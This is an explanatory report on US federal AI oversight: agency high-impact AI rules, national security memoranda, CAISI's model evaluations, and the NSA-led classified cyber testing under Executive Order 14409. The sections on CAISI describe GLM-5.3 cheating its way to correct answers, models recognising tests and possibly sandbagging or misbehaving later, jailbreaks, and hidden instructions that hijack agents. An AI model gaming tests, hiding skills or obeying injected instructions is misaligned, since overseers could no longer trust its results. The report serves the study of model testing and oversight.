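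These results would go into the impact assessment, along with the costs, the privacy risks and the independent reviewer's comments. The reviewer might object that the closed claims are five years old and that medical records have changed since. The official responsible could order a new test or accept the risk and sign.

Before launch, the agency would teach examiners where the model is unreliable. As a fail-safe, it might let the model speed up approvals but require an examiner to give independent reasons for every denial. Claimants could use the existing appeals process, which includes a hearing before a judge. The agency could monitor the model by checking how often its recommendations are overturned on appeal. Because appeals can take many months, it should also have examiners recheck a random sample of claims. If the vendor replaced the model with a version that behaved differently,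 the earlier tests might no longer apply and the agency would have to reassess it.

If the agency wanted to start before finishing the work, it could run a small pilot in one office. If a large backlog had left people without income, the chief AI officer might waive the independent review on the ground that delay would unacceptably impede a critical operation. The agency would publish a summary of the waiver, and the other practices would still apply.

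The agency could instead buy a model that only summarises the medical records, and conclude that the summary is not a principal basis for the decision. It would have to publish that conclusion, but could then skip the high-impact practices. This would be a mistake if busy examiners read only the summary, because the omission of an important test result could then decide a claim.

### How well agencies comply

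Most agencies were not ready for the first assessment deadline, which M-24-10 set for December 2024. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reports that agencies had identified 227 AI uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of these (91 per cent) received extensions of up to a year. Independent evaluation was among the practices agencies most often asked to delay.

A 43-day government shutdown delayed the next inventory, for 2025, from 2 December to 28 January 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says the inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105 per cent more than the 1,757 first reported for 2024. Agencies later added to the 2024 list, and FedScoop puts the updated total at 2,133, which makes the rise about 70 per cent. Part of that rise came from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it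 began to include research projects.

According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies called 12 per cent of their 2025 uses high-impact, compared with roughly 16 per cent in the two older categories a year before. The number of such uses still rose, from about 340 to about 430, because the inventory grew. NASA, which has only one high-impact use, accounts for some of the fall in the share, but without NASA the share would still have fallen to about 14 per cent.

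The wording of the definition may explain some of the rest. Agencies set aside the presumption of high impact for 110 uses. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who studied the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies did so because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether an AI that informs a person's decision is its principal basis. She would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision process. That test is easier to apply, but it would cover many more uses, including some in which the AI makes little difference.

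The federal personnel office has since encouraged agencies to interpret "high-impact" narrowly in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact. Vought's list includes hiring and the screening of applicants. Both positions can hold if officials evaluate each applicant themselves, but a tool that ranks 500 applicants will probably determine which applications they read closely.

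Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from uses. An agency may have good reason to correct a label, but removing it also means the agency no longer has to comply or shut the system down, and outsiders cannot easily check why a label was removed. For each deployed high-impact use, agencies answer nine extra questions, seven of them multiple-choice, such as whether they have tested the AI and whether there is an appeals process. They are not asked for the test results. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, published less about its risk management in 2025 than in 2024. Agencies post summaries of their waivers on their own websites, so it is hard to count waivers across the whole government.

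GAO had already made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in December 2023, and told 15 of them to fix incomplete or inaccurate inventories of their AI uses. At 11 agencies that GAO examined in *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025), reported uses rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year. GAO (2026) found that OMB's guidance does not fully address known privacy risks, such as the chance that a model will reveal sensitive information from its data.

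Some agencies still lack basic structures for governing AI. M-25-21 required large agencies to convene an AI governance board by July 2025. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general said in September 2026 that the agency needed such a board and better classification of its high-impact AI uses.

OMB's list of memoranda shows no replacement for M-25-21 as of 24 June 2026. The personnel office's August guidance and the inspector general's September report both still use the high-impact category.

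### National security uses

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command and similar work. It also exempts the intelligence agencies from the high-impact practices. The Defense Department must follow those practices for its other systems, even though it publishes no inventory.

Biden addressed national security uses of AI in October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25, with a framework that banned some uses and required risk assessments for others. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). His main aim was faster adoption, but he also required the AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system keeps working outside its intended conditions. Steerability and controllability bear on the loss of human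 control. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system.

NSPM-11 leaves the detailed rules to later documents. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had to issue a policy on governing AI in these systems by 3 September 2026, and it should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had to send the White House standard methods for testing and evaluating AI by 3 October. Officials can keep the methods classified, so the public may never learn which tests a model has to pass. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights and privacy in name only.

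Trump was also concerned about the developers' power over the government. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would need approval before making a major correction. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

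Congress had already given the Defense Department a separate duty to assess its AI. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, gave the department until June 2026 to form a team to assess and oversee its AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing the models, including standards for performance, testing and security. The framework is due eight months after the test methods under NSPM-11, so the department may have to reconcile two sets of standards.

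## Model testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, the testing unit within NIST, examines what a model could do for any user, including a hacker, while other federal agencies test AI for the particular jobs they want it to do. CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models. American companies give it access voluntarily, and it downloads models that developers have made public.

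### NIST's powers and its risk framework

NIST began in 1901 as the government's measurement laboratory. By statute, it can do research, develop measurement methods and help industry write standards, but it cannot license AI models, fine their developers or demand their records. It can sign research agreements with companies, and CAISI relies on these agreements for access to models before their public release.

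Congress told NIST in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, giving agencies and companies a common vocabulary. The framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. The hospital governs the risk by putting someone in charge and deciding how many wrong answers it would accept. It maps the risk by working out who will use the chatbot and how it could hurt them, for instance by giving a parent the adult dose for a child. It measures the risk by testing the chatbot on questions that pharmacists have already answered. It manages the risk by fixing the worst problems, sending overdose questions to a nurse and deciding when to switch the chatbot off.

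CAISI's work falls mostly under the "measure" function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework has no pass mark and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so two hospitals could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. In 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI, which covers dangers such as easier access to information about biological and chemical weapons. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

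### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. A year later the institute founded an international network of government testing bodies. The network's ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

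When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He kept the testing but gave it a narrower purpose. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the unit's newest name, lists its current tasks. The unit is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign models and look for backdoors in them, and resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies. The list does not include loss of human control, the third of the severe risks in Biden's order.

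Some of these tasks conflict. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI at home and abroad among CAISI's focus areas. That aim gives CAISI a reason to understate the faults of American models and overstate those of Chinese ones. Its results are therefore easier to trust when outsiders can repeat the tests.

### Agreements with developers

The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for early access to new models and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

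The two institutes jointly tested two models before their release, publishing the results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent.

In spring 2026, other leading American developers agreed to submit models before release. A group called TRAINS, led by CAISI, tests the models and brings in experts from other agencies. These experts help assess weapons risks, because the Energy Department's laboratories have weapons expertise that a standards institute lacks. The administration did not publish the terms of the agreements or say what it would do if a model did badly.

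Two other agreements from 2026 support the testing but provide no new models to test. NIST lists one with GSA, under which CAISI helps evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI. The other is a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without seeing all of it. Such software might one day let CAISI test a model without the developer handing over the model or CAISI revealing its questions.

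### An evaluation step by step

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods in detail. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI did not need permission to test it. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

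For comparison, CAISI tested American models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the tests of ability, it used versions without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests, but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. The public cannot get these versions, so these tests depended on the companies' cooperation.

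The center chose four areas to test: general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse. For hacking, it used ExploitBench, a public test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, then has up to 300 messages to build the strongest attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code.

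CAISI also limited how much the models could read and write in most of the longer tasks, so that none could win simply by working longer. It counted the text a model wrote at full weight and the new text the model read at 23 per cent, then added 2 per cent of all the text the model read, including repeats. A model that wrote 400,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 1 million were new, would use 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 tokens of a budget of 1 million.

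| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
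| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 36 points below it on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so a model's training data may have included its problems and solutions. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. PortBench also seems to be harder, which leaves more room for scores to differ, but the comparison is still a good reason for a government tester to have its own private tests.

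To combine the tests into one measure, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For general ability, CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 15 sets of tests. On its charts, a model's odds of success at a task increase tenfold with every 400 points. A model with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9, or a chance of about 53 per cent. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it reduces ability to a single number, so a model that is weak at everything except hacking could look harmless on the general chart. CAISI therefore calculated a separate measure for hacking.

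By these measures, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability, which put it about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 and was about four months behind.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI asked it 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve real attacks but no stated bad purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy, so the test did not measure whether GLM-5.2 would actually help someone make a pathogen.

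The hijacking tests placed the model in a simulated office, where it worked through emails, calendars and documents. CAISI hid instructions in them. For example, an email might tell the model to do something harmful for an attacker. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks was more successful, though it took longer to hijack GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models.

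CAISI would report problems in an American model privately to the developer. In 2025 it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An outsider could combine the flaws with a hijacking attack to control that computer and pose as the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A developer can do much less about flaws in an open-weight model once people have copied it.

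CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST published a summary on 17 July, a month after the model's release. The public had no official warning until then. If CAISI had received the model before release, the same three weeks of testing would have given defenders time to prepare.

### Results on Chinese models

Since the renaming, CAISI has mainly published evaluations of Chinese models. The first large one, in September 2025, covered three models from DeepSeek. GovConExec reports that CAISI compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 on 19 tests. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

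Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. The report's figures do show American models ahead, and they were still ahead in mid-2026, though the lead was shrinking. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model in April 2026 was eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*), and GLM-5.2 was about six months behind when it came out in June. UK AISI also found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, from 6–10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. This gap is probably the most useful thing CAISI measures for policy, because if an American company holds back a model due to its hacking skills, the gap is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a similar one.

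In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release and before the company had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

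CAISI's latest published evaluation, dated 17 September, covers GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. In tests that Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues ran for Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favours its own models, which resisted the same attacks. But outsiders can check the GLM-5.3 results because the model's weights are public.

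### How much a test result proves

A hacking test shows only the minimum a model can do, so a model that scores badly may still be capable of more. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, which did little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. Real attackers have months to work on a model and can train an open-weight one further.

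Attackers can also try more often than testers. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. The tester could accurately report ten failures, and a reader who concluded that the model was safe would be wrong.

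Even a correct answer can overstate a model's ability if the model cheated. An agent with internet access might find a published solution to a hacking puzzle instead of solving it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did, which takes far more time than counting correct answers alone.

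A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said someone seemed to be testing it. A model that recognises a test could pass a test of its safeguards and then misbehave in use, or deliberately do badly and so hide a dangerous skill. CAISI concentrates on tests of hacking skill, where this is a smaller problem than in tests of whether a model would deceive its users, because the model usually has no reason to fail.

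The simulated company network in the Kimi K3 tests was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the network's builders had made sure that it could be broken into. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access. They also tested Kimi K3 hastily. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, partly because of how the company hosted the model, and so had a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. The same report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, where CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent two weeks earlier, so small differences between reports do not mean much.

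For biological weapons, officials want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have. Because nobody can safely run the real task, a tester could give 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and let all of them use the internet but only half use the model. If 10 of the 50 without the model succeed and 20 of the 50 with it do, the model has doubled the success rate. Such trials need volunteers, laboratories and months of work, so testers often settle for written questions instead. In November 2026, NIST opened its draft guidance on these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027.

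All these limits are worse if the developer does not fully cooperate. The developer chooses which version of a model CAISI sees and when. A developer could hand over a model a few days before release, or keep its most capable model for internal use and never submit it.

### Resources and legal status

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 budget. The full amount would pay for 40 experts for a year, if each costs $250,000 in salary and overheads, and leave nothing for computers. Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI £100 million at the start. Critics see CAISI as too small for the number of models it has to follow, and the amount of testing in its reports suggests they are right. More computing power would not solve this, because the greater expense is the experts who build the tests and study the results, and AI companies can pay them much more than the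 government can. The Decoder reports that one long run of a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6.

The other main criticism of CAISI is that it cannot require companies to give it access to their models. Its defenders reply that companies are more open with a partner than with a regulator. Some evidence supports this: the companies supplied models without their usual filters, and OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in a day. A company that expected a fine might have shown CAISI as little as it could. But the argument applies only to companies that want to take part, and a developer with a dangerous model and a tight schedule has the most reason not to. Requiring access also would not necessarily end this openness. American banks, for example, must show their records to government examiners, who keep most of what they find confidential.

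The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release. For now, the administration has given the NSA the most sensitive work, the classified cyber benchmark. NIST has only a supporting role in the plans for sharing models with the government.

CAISI also lacks a secure legal basis, because one commerce secretary created it and another changed its name and mission, both without needing a vote in Congress. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to establish a testing centre at NIST by statute, but neither bill became law. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 proposed writing existing federal AI programmes into law. A statute could stop a future secretary from abolishing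 CAISI and give it a claim to regular funding. CAISI would still be unable to test a model against the developer's wishes unless Congress also required developers to provide access.

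## Classified cyber testing and early government access under Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA would lead classified tests of models' hacking ability, and developers would give the government early access to their strongest models. Developers can refuse, as they can with CAISI. CAISI's testing is more open, since it publishes many of its results and outsiders can repeat some of its tests.

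### From Mythos to the signed order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in networks (Insurance Journal, 2026). Such a model helps attackers as well as defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If a hospital's security staff get it a month before criminals do, they have a month to repair the flaws it finds.

By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Some officials preferred to give the government first access to new models but no power to block them. The order Trump signed comes close to that option.

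An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the testing in that draft mandatory, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it voluntary. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected in person to the 90-day period. Trump dropped the draft in May and signed a shorter version in June without a ceremony. Sacks praised the change to 30 days as a "game changer" because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases".

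### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) until 1 August to build the system. They had to consult several other officials, including the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, and the commerce secretary (acting through NIST).

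The departments had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests for comparing the hacking abilities of different models. They also had to set the threshold of ability at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. In a hypothetical example, the benchmark might contain 50 unpublished flaws in common software, and the threshold might be working attacks on at least 20 of them. Trump told the departments to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can make it harder as models improve without waiting for a new order.

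If the tests were public, a developer could train its model to fail them, and a hacker could learn which attacks the government fears most. But secrecy means a developer has to ask officials whether its next model will cross the threshold, whereas it could estimate this itself under Biden's compute threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

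The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. In the Federal Register text, the words "such a determination" follow a sentence about the threshold, so on a strict reading the director decides only where the threshold lies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats the director as also deciding whether each model passes the threshold. This is probably right, because the order gives that job to no one else. The director does not need anyone's agreement, and the order gives developers no right to appeal the result.

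### Thirty days before the trusted partners

The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against insider theft. The developer and the government then jointly choose trusted partners, which get the model early to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

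The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not when it releases the model to the public. Many accounts are imprecise about this. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the period as coming before public release, and *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as coming before the developer discloses the model. The security publication teiss describes it correctly. The word "other" also suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner and gets access first.

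Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public on 1 June 2027. Its calendar might look like this:

| Date | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether the unfinished model is a covered frontier model | None |
| 22 March | The NSA director decides that it is | None |
| 1 April | The government gets access | No more than 30 days before the partners |
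| 1 May | Trusted partners, including a power company and a bank, get access | None |
| 1 June | The developer releases the model to everyone | None |

The government would get the model 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. If the 30-day period ended at public release instead, the government would get the model on 2 May, a day after the power company.

The order sets a maximum but no minimum length for the government's early access, so a developer could offer ten days or only two. It also requires no gap between the partners' access and public release, so a developer could release the model the day after the partners received it, leaving the partners almost no time to repair anything. But the NSA has no deadline for its decision, so the whole process could take much longer than 30 days. Sacks's claim that the review delays nothing holds only if the NSA decides quickly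 and the developer has other work to finish in the meantime, such as building safeguards.

Thirty days should be enough for a standard set of tests, since CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2, but it leaves little time to study surprising results or to find out what a model can do after further training. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review as a possible weakness of the scheme. It also points out that government systems holding sensitive details of several frontier models would attract hackers.

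Section 3 does not let the government stop a model's release if the tests go badly. Trump included a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government therefore cannot use section 3 to create a system like the one for new medicines, which need government approval before they can be sold. However, the clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

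### The order's other tasks

Most of the order concerns defence against hackers who use AI, and the deadlines were short.

| Task | Lead | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Do the same for the Defense Department's systems | Defense Department | 2 July |
| Issue binding cyber directives for civilian agencies, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools | CISA | 2 July |
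| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | OMB | 2 July |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Develop the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking | Attorney general | None |

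The clearinghouse matters most for the testing scheme, because early access is of little use if nobody repairs the flaws a model finds. If two companies' models found the same flaw in software that controls water pumps, the clearinghouse would confirm that the flaw is real, keep the companies from duplicating each other's searches, and help get a patch to the utilities most at risk first. Companies would take part voluntarily.

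The administration says it met the deadline for the framework, but it is less clear whether agencies met the others. The Congressional Research Service listed the July tasks a week after they were due, but did not say which ones agencies had finished. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework the last action the order required, which suggests that agencies had completed the rest, but the paper gives no results for those other actions. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, mentions Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI cyber defence and find vulnerabilities, which is close to what Trump wanted from the clearinghouse.

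### What is known of the August framework

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with a larger group of companies. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. In June, the White House was still pressing Meta to submit models as OpenAI and Google did, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

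The White House gave the details only to companies in the process. What outsiders know comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account:

- the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition;
- it leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release;
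- during the 30 days, companies must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who uses it;
- officials from several offices carry out the review;
- companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release.

This definition could be wider than the order's, because "national security risks" might include help with biological weapons, whereas the order mentions only cyber capabilities. It is also narrower in one respect, because it makes an exception for open models that the order does not.

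Nolan reads the limit on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of its model before release, which many earlier proposals neglected. The limit would also be awkward to follow, since engineers need to use a nearly finished model to finish it.

The preference for nearly finished models helps testers learn what the public will get, because a developer can change a model a great deal in its last weeks of training. But by then the developer has announced a release date, customers are waiting, and thoroughly repairing a serious problem is expensive.

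The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark explains why the administration thinks it may keep the framework private, but not what harm publication would do. Details of how companies store the models might help a thief, but information about who qualifies, how to apply and how officials choose the partners seems unlikely to. The White House could publish that information and withhold the rest.

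The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies such as Britain have their own testers, so a ban on sharing would reduce the number of experts who see a dangerous model before its release. The secrecy also hurts American companies outside the process, which Semafor noted would face a complicated choice about whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not seen.

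### The models reviewed so far

The government was reviewing models before it had a framework for doing so. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but on 26 June it gave access only to around 20 organisations, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes as approved by the government. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The administration agreed to a wider launch in early July, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in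 July.

The best-documented review since then is of OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August, three days after the White House meeting, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and slowed its development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had confirmed that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The first testers with full access to these abilities included the U.S. government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

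Altman confirmed the review in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called it a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The Astra case shows that at least one leading developer used the scheme for a very capable model. It is weaker evidence that the scheme made anyone safer. OpenAI, not the NSA, set the "critical" threshold, and OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown. Altman did not disclose what the reviewers found, or whether the NSA director had designated Astra a covered frontier model. Other partners were also among the first testers, so it is unclear whether the government had exclusive access to Astra for any of the 30 days.

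### How voluntary the review is

The order does not impose any duties on developers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objects that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A person familiar with the White House discussions said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

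Other critics think leading American companies have little real choice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme "de facto licensing". It points out that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that rarely agrees with the Center about regulation, also sees a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything Biden did.

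The sequence of events does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, since the company had been working voluntarily with the administration on the release. But Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news", so OpenAI clearly did not want it, and the company had just watched a rival lose its best products. The system is probably less voluntary for the largest American companies than the executive order's wording suggests, though it is entirely voluntary for a small company that the White House never invited or a developer in Beijing.

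The administration defends the voluntary approach as a matter of policy. In the order, Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the result a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. The administration also had little legal alternative because, as Just Security notes, the order relies on no statute that would support a mandatory system. Informal pressure avoids that problem, but a developer that gives in to a telephone call has no formal refusal to challenge in court.

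### Dangers and models outside the tests

The order covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would stay below the NSA's threshold. CAISI's separate agreements with developers partly fill this gap by providing for tests of biological and chemical risks. Neither the order nor CAISI's list of tasks covers loss of human control.

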